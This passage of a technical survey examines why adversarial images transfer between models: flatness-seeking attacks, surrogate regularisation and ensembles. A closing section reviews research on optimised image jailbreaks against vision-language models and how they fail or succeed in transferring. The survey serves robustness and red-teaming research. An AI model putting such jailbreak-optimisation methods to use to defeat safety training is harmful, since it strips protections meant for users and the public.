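| GNP | 100.0 | 45.8 | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| VMI | 99.6 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 54.6 |
| EMI | 100.0 | 64.3 | 25.2 | 58.3 |
| RAP | 99.9 | 63.0 | 23.8 | 58.4 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

RAP improves on momentum by 24 points, but so does EMI, which was not designed to find flat regions. GRA does much better than both. GNP, the penalty at a single point, helps least. RAP may be at a disadvantage because the benchmark usually runs untargeted attacks for ten iterations, while Qin and colleagues ran RAP for 400.

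*Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) gives a fairer comparison for PGN, because every sampling attack used five neighbours per step, drawn from the same range. The mean success rates over eight targets, excluding the surrogate ResNet-50, were 56.8% for momentum, 73.5% for VMI, 78.1% for GRA and 79.6% for PGN. Most of PGN's improvement over momentum was therefore possible without a flatness penalty.

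### What the transferability bound proves

Fan and colleagues set out to test the belief that flat adversarial images must transfer better. They define D as the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss on the same image. Writing F for the surrogate's probability for the correct label, they derive this bound for small perturbations:

E[D(x + δ)²] ≤ E[D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖²]
+ (1 + C) E[‖δ‖²‖∇log F(x + δ)‖²]
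+ 2 E[‖δ‖² Σᵢ |∂²log F(x + δ)/∂xᵢ²|]

E is the average over images, and C is a constant no greater than 1. The first line measures how much the two models differ on ordinary pictures. The second contains the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image, and the third contains its curvature.

There are five assumptions. The probability density of natural images is bounded, and so is its gradient. An adversarial image is no more probable than the original, and its loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target. The surrogate is a ResNet-like network that alternates linear layers with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

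Fan and colleagues identify flatness with the slope in the second line. They argue that the third line shows flatness is not enough, since the curvature may still be large where the slope is small. Their example is sin(x²). Its slope is zero at every peak, but its second derivative is −2π at the first peak to the right of zero and −10π at the next. A penalty on the slope at the image itself does not favor a broad peak over a narrow one, which may be why GNP gains so little in the benchmark.

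The example is sound, but the theorem gives weaker support than the paper suggests. It only puts an upper bound on the gap between the models, so when the curvature term is large, the actual gap may be large or small. Showing that flat images can transfer badly requires an example or a lower bound.

The curvature term also looks avoidable. To bound the difference between the two models' gradients, a and b, the proof expands

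‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b

and assumes that a·b is not negative, because the attack has some effect on both models. The last part, −2a·b, is then zero or negative, and simply dropping it would give a tighter bound with no curvature in it. The proof replaces it with a positive curvature term instead. It also treats the second derivatives of F as zero, in which case the sum in the third line equals ‖∇log F‖², the same squared slope that is already in the second line. Under the proof's own assumptions, then, curvature is not a separate influence on transfer.

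The perturbation may also be too large for the bound, which holds for small ‖δ‖². On a 224-by-224 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of 16/255 allows ‖δ‖² to reach 593. Fan and colleagues reply that an attack takes many small steps and that the approximation is accurate for each of them, but this doesn't make it accurate for the whole perturbation.

Their conclusion is still right, and the earlier pair of linear models is a simpler proof. A linear surrogate has no curvature and the same slope everywhere, so no image is in a flatter region than any other. RAP's inner search changes nothing, because the gradient at x + δ + n equals the gradient at x + δ, and the attack overfits the surrogate just as much as it did without the search. Flatness-seeking attacks can only help with differences between models that involve curvature.

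For transfer, the loss around the image must be high as well as flat, since the loss is also flat around an unaltered photograph that the surrogate classifies with great confidence. TPA, the attack that Fan and colleagues propose, penalises the gradient norm at random neighbours, much as PGN does. As they increased the penalty, transfer rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the attack putting too much weight on flatness and too little on whether the region fools the surrogate.

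In their tests, TPA images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP. A paper that questions flatness therefore also reports some of the best results for an attack that searches for flat regions. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, which used different settings, TPA fooled ViT on 66.5% of images and did slightly worse than PGN overall.

### Deceptive flatness and flat paths

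Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that attacks like PGN can settle on a small flat patch with steep ground around it. They call this "deceptive flatness" and distinguish two measures over a neighbourhood of radius ξ:

- Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in the loss between the image and any point in the neighbourhood. This is what RAP tries to reduce.
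- First-order flatness is ξ times the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood, which PGN tries to reduce.

On these definitions, the second measure should be large for a flat patch with steep surroundings. The loss cannot fall by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope on the way, so in an ordinary ball of radius ξ the first measure is never larger than the second. If the steepest slope is small, so is the largest drop. Deceptive flatness is therefore a weakness of the search rather than a third kind of surface. It can only arise when the attack samples too few points to find the steep ground, or when that ground lies outside the neighbourhood.

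The paper also gives an upper bound on the target's attack loss near the image. Attack loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so lower is better for the attacker. The bound is the sum of the surrogate's attack loss, a flatness term, and the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. The attack can reduce the first two terms but has no control over the third, where surrogate overfitting would show up.

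Tao and colleagues say that earlier methods flatten the loss surface at the lowest point near the image but ignore the surface between that point and the image. Their attack, PFA, adds to its objective the average loss at five points on a short straight line downhill from the current image, not along the route the attack has taken.

The average loss is a questionable measure of flatness. If the loss falls steadily from 10 to 6 along one path and stays at 5 along another, PFA ranks the first path higher because its average is 8. Tao and colleagues nevertheless call the lack of flatness along the path "the primary cause of low adversarial transferability". In their own comparison, with images made on ResNet-50, PFA averaged 80.9% over the eight targets and PGN 79.6%. PFA computes six gradients per sampled neighbour and PGN computes two, so the extra 1.3 points may come from the extra computation.

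### Flatness or averaging?

Nearly all of these attacks average gradients from several points, which could improve transfer for the same reason that momentum and random resizing do, whether or not the image ends up on flat ground. Here is what four of the attacks average for each neighbour they sample, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. AFA is the attack from *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, and the PGN weights are the ones used in that paper:

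| Attack | Gradients per neighbour | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| PGN | 2 | 0.5 each |
| NHTR | 3 | 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 |
| AFA | 4 | About 0.25 each |
| PFA | 6 | 0.9 at the neighbour, 0.02 at each point on the path |

AFA's flatness term consists of differences between gradients, which have a weight of less than 0.002 in the listed settings. The flatness objective performed poorly alone, but transfer improved greatly when Zhang, Wang and colleagues directly added the gradients at three nearby points. The result is almost exactly a plain average of four gradients. NCS similarly gives the standard deviation of the loss a weight of about 0.0006.

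Removing AFA's components one by one shows how much each contributes. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum plus random neighbours had an average success rate of 58.5% over six targets. The full objective raised this to 67.5%, and a better way of choosing neighbours raised it to 69.0%. The first gain may not come from flatness alone, because the full objective also uses four gradients per neighbour instead of one. According to the paper, random neighbours without a flatness term already improved on ordinary momentum by about 35%.

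It is hard to separate the two explanations even in theory. Suppose an attack maximises the average loss over random neighbours in a cube that extends ξ on either side of the image. To second order, that average is

L(x_adv) + (ξ²/6) · tr(H)

where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. Averaging therefore rewards low curvature automatically, with no flatness term in the objective. An experiment that finds averaging sufficient does not refute the flatness explanation, and one that finds flatter images after averaging does not confirm it.

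The sizes of the neighbourhoods make a purely local explanation doubtful, though. Long and colleagues got the best transfer with neighbours up to 48/255 away in each pixel value, three times the limit on the perturbation. Uniform noise of that size typically changes a pixel value by about 28 on the 0–255 scale, whereas the original photograph is never more than 16 away. Qiu and colleagues got their best results at 32/255. Second derivatives at the adversarial image are a poor guide to the loss at such distances, where sampling looks more like the random transformations of the previous section.

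RAP provides the best evidence that flatness helps beyond averaging gradients, because it takes each step from a single gradient at the worst point it has found. Qin and colleagues compared it with averaging over ten random resizings per step, adding each method to the same base attack, which used momentum, blurring and resizing. RAP needs nine gradients per step, so the computation was about equal. The targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 was 10.9% for the base attack, 11.2% with averaging, 28.3% with RAP and 32.8% with both.

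However, the base attack already used random resizing, so ten more resizings may have had little to add. Averaging over random noise, as VMI does, raised the same rate to 21.6%, a gain more than half as large as RAP's. A more convincing test would give every attack the same number of gradients and the same final loss on the surrogate, vary only the flatness, and check whether transfer changed with it.

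Small differences between these attacks also depend on who runs them. For adversarial images made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, Qiu and colleagues report success rates of 91.2% for their own attack, NCS, and 90.6% for PGN. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report nearly the same rate for PGN, 90.5%, but 82.5% for NCS.

### Reading plots of the loss surface

Papers on flatness usually plot the surrogate's loss around a finished adversarial image, commonly by moving the image along two random directions in pixel space. Qin and colleagues used one direction at a time and averaged the curves for 20 random directions. In these plots, the loss tends to have a broader peak around images from flatness-seeking attacks than around images from momentum attacks.

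A steep drop in such a plot is real, but a flat plot is much weaker evidence that the loss is flat, because it shows only two directions in a space that has 150,528 dimensions for a 224 by 224 color image. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, in size. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of −100 in one direction and zero in all the others. Along a random direction, the average second derivative is −100/150,528, or about −0.0007. The plot would look level, although a small shift in the curved direction could defeat the attack.

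Another problem is that Long and colleagues and Tao and colleagues each plotted only two images, chosen at random from a thousand. The vertical scales can also mislead. Long and colleagues' plots are meant to show that NHTR finds the flattest regions, but judging by the axis labels for one of their two images, the loss varies by about 13.8 across the plot for NHTR, compared with 12.4 for PGN and 11.9 for RAP.

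Most importantly, a plot of the surrogate's loss contains no information about the target. Under this explanation, the target's loss surface is a shifted version of the surrogate's. Checking that would require plotting both models' losses around the same image and along the same directions, including those in which the models differ most.

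## Choosing and smoothing the surrogate

The attacks so far use a fully trained network as the surrogate and change only how they optimise the image. Another approach is to keep the attack the same and give it a surrogate with fewer peculiarities to exploit. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) asked how long such a surrogate should train. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, ran plain I-FGSM on the network after each epoch (one pass through the training data), and tested the resulting images on ten fully trained targets per dataset.

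### Stopping the surrogate's training early

Transfer was usually best about one-third or two-thirds of the way through training. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, stopping there raised average success on CIFAR-10 from 56.1% to 70.2%, but on ImageNet only from 17.8% to 20.0%.

The timing of the peak in transfer depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. On CIFAR-10, training ran for 150 epochs, and the learning rate was divided by ten after epoch 50 and again after epoch 100. For all ten targets, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55. Gubri and colleagues then trained five more surrogates with a single drop, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer jumped after the drop in all five, though less when the drop came at epoch 25, before the network had settled. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak, so the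 number of epochs alone doesn't explain why early stopping works.

They also measured sharpness in weight space, which is how steeply the training loss curves when the weights change and the images stay fixed. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace both fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped. As training continued, sharpness gradually rose again and transfer declined. They suggest that large steps bounce the weights between the walls of a valley, smaller steps let them descend, and further training takes them into a narrow hole where the network's features are too specific. Lowering the learning rate also changes much else about a network, so these curves alone can't show that sharpness caused the changes in transfer.

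Gubri and colleagues found evidence against an older explanation of why early stopping helps, which is that networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. Robust features are patterns that still predict the right category after a small adversarial change. The researchers trained surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly one kind of feature. Whether trained on the robust or the non-robust version, the surrogate got better at producing transferable images and then worse, at about the same epochs as an ordinary surrogate. If the older explanation were right, the surrogate trained on the robust version should have got steadily worse, and the one trained on the non-robust version should have got better.

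They also ran the test in reverse, with an ordinary surrogate and targets trained on the altered datasets. The same stage of the surrogate's training worked best against all four targets, robust and non-robust. This is good evidence against the idea that a network simply swaps one kind of feature for the other as it trains. The evidence is indirect, though, because they inferred what a network had learned from how well its adversarial images transferred.

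### Training for flat weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions of weight space directly. Each training step has two parts:

ŵ = w + ρ · ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η∇L(ŵ)

Each SAM update to the surrogate has two steps. The first moves the weights w a distance ρ in the direction that raises the training loss fastest. The second computes the gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original weights, with learning rate η. RAP applies a similar method to pixels during the attack, while SAM is used only in training, before the attack begins.

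SAM's inventors used ρ = 0.05. Gubri and colleagues found that 0.3 was best for transfer. These are average success rates over ten targets for surrogates with the ResNet-50 architecture, in per cent, at 4/255:

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost (ImageNet, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1, 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77, 0.36 |
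| Slight adversarial training | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4, 8 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2, 2 |

SAM improved transfer over early stopping by 28.8 percentage points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10. A more accurate surrogate does not explain the gain, since a ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 69.8% with standard training, 70.3% with SAM at the usual ρ and 67.9% at the larger ρ. Not every regulariser would have worked. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, gave the best transfer at the strength used to train the target, and transfer fell when Gubri and colleagues made it stronger.

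SAM also improves most methods that regularise the image. On ImageNet, random resizing with an ordinary surrogate reached 47.0%, about the same as the plain attack with a SAM surrogate, and the two together reached 72.5%. The exception was LGV, which attacks a series of copies of the surrogate saved during extra training. SAM raised its result only from 53.5% to 54.7%, so LGV and SAM probably remove many of the same peculiarities.

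It isn't obvious why flatness in the weights should matter to an attack on pixels. Part of the answer may lie in the first layer. If W is its weight matrix, then

W(x + δ) = (W + E)x, where E = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

Perturbing the image by δ therefore has the same effect on the network as changing its first-layer weights by E, so a network that tolerates small weight changes should also tolerate some image changes. But E is different for every image, while SAM shifts the weights once for a whole batch. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements in which SAM smoothed the loss as a function of the pixels, but much less than penalties that target this smoothness directly, so something else must contribute to SAM's success.

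### A little adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on attacked pictures. It minimises the average over the training set of

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where r is the perturbation limit during training, separate from the ε of the later attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that as r increased from zero, the network first became a better surrogate and then a worse one. They explain the rise and fall with two quantities.

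- Smoothness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over images. A smaller value means a smoother model, whose gradient changes less as the image moves.
- Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients for the same image, g·g′/(‖g‖‖g′‖), again averaged.

The linear models used earlier are perfectly smooth, but their gradient similarity is only 0.1, so attacks transfer poorly between them.

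Adversarial training improves smoothness almost by definition. If the loss is at a local minimum at the training picture, the worst perturbation of length r raises it by about ½σr², where σ is the largest eigenvalue. Training against that perturbation therefore penalises σ, and more heavily as r grows. Away from a minimum, it also penalises the slope. In the experiments, σ fell steeply at small r and little after that, while similarity to the targets' gradients declined gradually throughout. A small r therefore improves smoothness more than it reduces similarity, but raising r further mostly reduces similarity.

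The reason similarity declines is less certain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, so a network trained on them has in effect learned from different data than the target network. To test this, they changed the training data in two other ways: CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes their labels, and label smoothing, which moves a small share of the correct label's weight to the wrong categories. They also tried input regularisation, which leaves the data unchanged and penalises either the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels or that of the model's raw scores (the Jacobian).

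The table has the average success of untargeted PGD at 8/255 over four targets, in per cent. ImageNette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 27 |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 19 | 8 |
| Label smoothing, weakest setting | 50 | 11 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 58 |
| Input gradient penalty | 95 | 68 |
| Input Jacobian penalty | 94 | 70 |
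| SAM | 97 | 52 |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 98 | 77 |

Label smoothing made the surrogate smoother on both datasets but still cut transfer sharply. Gradient similarity between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10 was 0.141 with standard training and 0.047 with label smoothing. SAM raised it to 0.196, and SAM with the Jacobian penalty raised it to 0.219. This higher similarity probably explains the rest of SAM's transfer gain. The input gradient penalty left similarity almost unchanged, at 0.139, so its gain seems to come from smoothness.

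Even at the highest of these figures, the two gradients are 77 degrees apart. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in magnitude, so slight agreement across many pixels is enough to fool most targets.

Across all the surrogates, smoothness and similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, depending on the target and ε. Similarity usually correlated more strongly with transfer than smoothness did. Smoothness generally mattered more at larger ε, as expected if a gradient has to stay valid over a longer distance. The success rate of attacks on the surrogate itself had almost no correlation with transfer (between −0.16 and 0.20), but these attacks nearly always succeed, which leaves little variation to correlate with transfer.

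The theory behind the two quantities is less exact than these figures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues derive the quantities from a lower bound on transfer, but the bound uses the worst values over all images, while the experiments measure averages. Because an attacker can't compute similarity to a target without the target's gradients, the team recommends combining training methods that score well on each quantity among the models the attacker has.

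Other experiments make it doubtful that there is one best level of robustness. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained surrogates beat standard ones at ε = 16. Averaged over 32 pairs of models, standard targets kept 26.6% accuracy on images from adversarially trained surrogates and 32.9% on images from standard ones. The gap was much wider for adversarially trained targets, which kept 13.2% and 48.1% respectively. All the robust networks were trained with the same recipe, so the experiment can't show whether transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases, but it shows that adversarial training need not make a surrogate worse when the attack's limit is large. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that the best r changed with the limit on the attack.

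*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and tested one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between robustness and transfer were between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. But ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the correlation can be near zero if transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases.

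### Lipschitz-regularised surrogates

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, lowered this constant in existing networks by training them for ten more epochs on

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

A second version penalises curvature instead of slope, and a third combines the two. Estimating the slope from the loss at two nearby points keeps the amount of computation low. The combined version reduced the measured constant of a ResNet-50 from about 977 to 50.

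With this surrogate, plain PGD at 8/255 fooled ten other ImageNet models about 70% of the time, compared with 28% when the original ResNet-50 was the surrogate. The attack fooled the surrogate itself 100% of the time in both cases. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, average transfer rose from 38.8% to 68.9%, while success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 99.93%.

Regularising the surrogate weakens the attack on the surrogate itself, which is clear from the loss but barely visible in success rates. Wu and colleagues plotted the loss for PGD images made on a DenseNet and tested on a ResNet-18. When the DenseNet was regularised, the images reached a much lower loss on it and a higher loss on the ResNet-18. This is the most direct measurement so far of attack strength on the surrogate falling as transfer improves.

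The two surrogate losses need careful comparison because they come from different networks, one of which was deliberately made harder to attack. In the linear example, suppose regularisation shrinks the surrogate's private part from v to v/3. The best attack on the new surrogate gains 1.41ε, compared with 3.16ε for the best attack on the old one. But the new perturbation still gains 2.83ε on the old surrogate, so most of the apparent loss of strength comes from the new surrogate's resistance, and only about a fifth comes from the perturbation's change of direction.

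A gradient penalty shrinks the sensitivities that the surrogate can lose without fitting the training data much worse, whether or not other models share them. This helps transfer if most of those sensitivities are specific to the surrogate, and the results suggest that they often are.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) smooths the surrogate's loss surface in about ten steps rather than whole epochs. It also concludes that optimising harder against the surrogate does not by itself improve transfer.

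### Several surrogates at once

If surrogates are an attack's training data, the standard way to reduce overfitting is to use more of them. In the linear example, averaging four surrogates raised the gain on a new target from 0.32ε to 0.55ε. With N surrogates the gain is ε/√(1 + 9/N), which is 0.83ε for twenty. The gain can't exceed ε, so each extra surrogate helps less than the last. Averaging also doesn't prevent overfitting to features that all the surrogates share and the target lacks, which could happen when every surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer.

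In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic ensemble attack on four convolutional networks fooled ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%. The momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone fooled them on 14.5% and 28.1%. SVRE, a more elaborate ensemble method that corrects for differences between the surrogates' gradients, did no better than the basic ensemble on average across the four transformers.

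Yao and colleagues split the transferability error into separate contributions. Let f be a model's output on the adversarial image, f̄ its average over all models in the distribution, and y the correct label. For squared error, the expected loss is

E[(f − y)²] = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f)

They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. The error is the highest achievable loss minus both terms, so it falls when the average model is badly wrong and when the models disagree.

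The second half of that advice is doubtful. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a negative output is a mistake. If one adversarial image makes every model output −1, vulnerability is 4, diversity is 0 and the image fools all of them. If another makes half the models output −3 and the other half output 1, vulnerability is still 4, but diversity is also 4 and the image fools only half of them. The second image has twice the expected loss, and so a smaller transferability error, even though it fools fewer models.

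In practice the diversity term hardly matters. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks with different architectures, data transformations and weight decay, and attacked a ResNet-18 using up to 18 of them at once. The attack succeeded more often as they added models. Diversity was about a tenth the size of the loss as the attack progressed. On CIFAR-10 it was about a hundredth the size of vulnerability, and it sometimes fell as the ensemble grew.

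The theory is more convincing about diversity among the surrogates. A second result, an upper bound on the error, becomes tighter when the surrogates' weights depend less on one another. It also supports using simpler surrogates where overfitting is a problem. This fits poorly with Gubri and colleagues' finding that stronger weight decay made ResNet-50 a worse surrogate, though a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

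The obvious drawback of an ensemble is that every step needs a gradient from every model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, avoid this by drawing a few models at random at each step, much as training draws a small batch of pictures. They had 20 convolutional networks available and ran momentum attacks for ten steps at ε = 16. These are success rates in per cent, with the average taken over eight targets, four of them defended:

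| Models per step | Gradients in total | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 40 | 54.7 | 72.6 |
| A random 4 of the 20 | 40 | 77.3 | 88.4 |
| All 20 | 200 | 85.5 | 93.2 |

Random selection achieved about three-quarters of the gain from using all 20 models, with a fifth of the computation. Ten draws of four include about 18 of the 20 models on average, and momentum carries each model's gradient into later steps, so the attack averages over nearly the whole collection without using all 20 models in any one step. The benefit was smaller for attacks that already sample many transformed copies of the image. For SSA, which varies the image's frequencies, the three averages were 92.6%, 95.9% and 97.7%.

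### When the surrogate flatters the attack

A high transfer rate may reflect the surrogate more than the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), using 500 images that every compared model classified correctly before the attack. At the usual limit of 16/255, untargeted PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three newer networks 6.2% of the time on average. OPS, the strongest of the specialised attacks they tried, reached 71.9% from the same surrogate. But plain PGD reached 78.5% when they made the images on an adversarially trained Swin transformer.

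That average covers four ordinary targets, including a standard Swin. The average is almost the same, 78.3%, on the three targets that the ResNet-50 figure covers. Changing the surrogate therefore helped PGD more than a decade of improvements to the attack did.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that such rates can overstate transfer, because a large untargeted perturbation may damage the picture's content enough to confuse any model. They propose stricter tests. The rates below are averages over the same three targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

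| Test | PGD (%) | OPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Both attacks still succeeded on the surrogate at least 95% of the time in every test, so failed optimisation can't explain the drop in transfer. Some of the drop would happen whatever the cause of transfer, since nearly every attack transfers less at a smaller ε. The listed settings also limit targeted attacks to ten steps, and regularised targeted attacks usually need far more.

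Perturbation size alone can't explain why the images transferred, because PGD had the same 16/255 limit on both surrogates and only the images made on the robust one transferred. A robust network's gradients concentrate on the object in the picture, so its perturbations may alter content that every classifier uses. Whether that counts as distortion of the picture or a weakness the classifiers share depends partly on definitions, and comparing the classifiers' accuracy with people's on the same images would help to settle it.

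The results for robust surrogates also change at the smaller limit. At 4/255, images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, although the two have the same architecture. Images made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time. The robust network is hard to fool in the first place, and PGD succeeded on it only 32.2% of the time. Among four robust classifiers of different architectures, PGD and OPS transferred almost equally well, at 5.8% and 5.9%, so OPS lost the large advantage it had with an ordinary surrogate.

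## Unbounded images against vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In many open VLMs, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connector network converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the reply. Developers usually train the language model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. An attacker can optimise an image to jailbreak a VLM in much the same way as they would optimise one to fool a classifier.

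Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single image that works with many different harmful requests. Each image started as random noise or an ordinary photograph, and the attack could change it by any amount. The choice of starting image made no difference to the results.

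### Success on every surrogate, almost none elsewhere

The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), then rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. The percentages are therefore average ratings, not the share of requests that succeeded.

They first made images on one VLM at a time, using 30 different surrogates. Every image worked on its surrogate within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been through safety training. None worked on any other VLM, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

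Next they made images against three groups of eight VLMs, attacking all eight models in a group at once. Each image worked on every model in its group and failed on every VLM outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss. Running the attack for much longer did not produce transfer either, which matches the plateau in plain targeted attacks on classifiers.

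The images also worked on harmful requests that the researchers had held back, so the attack had overfitted to the models but not to the requests. The analogy with training roughly predicts this, because one of the request collections had 416 training examples, while the largest group of models had eight.

The groups' failure is harder to explain. In the linear example, averaging eight surrogates raises the gain on a new target from 0.32ε to 0.69ε. But eight VLMs were no better than one, apparently because different VLMs shared so little.

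Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and the attacks they ran used neither random transformations nor a smoothness penalty.

Some earlier work had reported transfer. Niu and colleagues made images on three VLMs and tested them on several others, counting a reply as a success if it did not begin with a stock refusal. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this counts nonsense as success, and that the paper does not report refusal rates for the same requests without an adversarial image. The reported success rate on LLaVA, an open VLM, was about 25%, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found on their own VLMs with no attack. When they gave LLaVA the request from the Niu paper's main example without any image, the reply was almost the same.

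### Transfer between near-identical models

To find cases where transfer did happen, the researchers turned to VLMs that began with identical weights and differed in one detail of training. The ratings, in per cent, are approximate:

| How the target differed from the surrogate | Target, no attack | Target, attacked | Surrogate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | 15 | 40–60 | 87.5 |
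| Three passes through the same data instead of one | 30 | 40 | 87.5 |

With additional training data, between a third and three-fifths of the image's effect carried over to the target, but only about a sixth did with two more passes through the same data. That last figure is uncertain, because Schaeffer and colleagues saw results vary by about 10 points on many VLMs just from the randomness in how a model picks its words. Transfer was better to copies saved after 1.25 or 1.5 passes and fell as training went on, and this trend is more convincing than the single figure.

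In a third variation, the image had no effect on the target, even though the two VLMs had the same image encoder and had started from the same language model. The surrogate's developers had trained the connector and the language model together from the start, while the target's connector was trained alone before both were trained together. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image information enters the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

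Larger groups did help when all the models were nearly identical. Transfer improved as the number of surrogates rose from one to two to eight, and with eight the target's rating came close to the maximum. The VLM with the separately trained connector was again the exception, resisting even the group of eight. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a target. The paper also gives no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

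### Are there too many possible images?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attack may have "too many degrees of freedom". They compare it with a well-known attack on language models that adds a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request and often transfers. With a vocabulary of at most 160,000 tokens, the number of possible strings is

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^786,432, or about 10^1,900,000, possible images. If a huge number of these jailbreak any given VLM, the search can end at one that works only on the surrogate. Requiring the image to jailbreak seven more models as well would still leave a huge number to choose from. This would explain why attacking eight VLMs at once was as easy as attacking one, and it is why the researchers suggested constraints and regularisation as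 remedies.

Text attacks on VLMs also fit the conjecture. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised short strings of text on pairs of VLMs from the same family and tested them on 14 other models. Success rates on those models ranged from 0% to 100%, whereas images had almost never transferred within that family. But text and images differ in more than the number of possible inputs, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to where in the model each attack acts.

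Results on classifiers are a problem for the conjecture. Under the usual limit of 16/255, each value in a perturbation has 33 possible levels, so a 224-by-224 picture has about 10^229,000 possible perturbations. That number is far closer to the number of possible images than to the number of possible text strings, yet most of the plain PGD images that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues made on ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121. Halving the limit shrinks the set of perturbations by a factor of more than 10^43,000, but transfer fell.

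The exceptions among VLMs also support this. Transfer between near-identical models was sometimes almost complete, even though they took images from the same enormous set as the others. The difference was that these models were more similar to each other.

Transfer depends on what share of the images that work on the surrogate also work on the target, and allowing more images need not lower that share. In the linear example, suppose the attacker may change the image only within a randomly chosen quarter of its dimensions. The part of the surrogate's sensitivity vector w in those dimensions is about half as long as w, so the gain on the surrogate falls from 3.16ε to about 1.58ε, while the gain on the target falls from 0.32ε to about 0.16ε. The target's gain is still about a tenth of the surrogate's, so the attack overfits just as much as before.

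Experiments on classifiers confirm that removing dimensions weakens an attack. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted perturbations to subspaces of various sizes and found that attacks were hard to make in small subspaces, even at a large ε. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grew. High input dimensionality may partly explain why attacks succeeded so quickly on every VLM, but neither result is about transfer.

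Most of the extra dimensions also contribute little individually. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* shows that the loss can rise at least α times as fast as it does along the gradient in at most k perpendicular directions, where k is the smaller of 1/α², rounded down, and the number of values in the image. For α = 0.1, the limit is 100 directions, whether the image has 150,528 values or 786,432.

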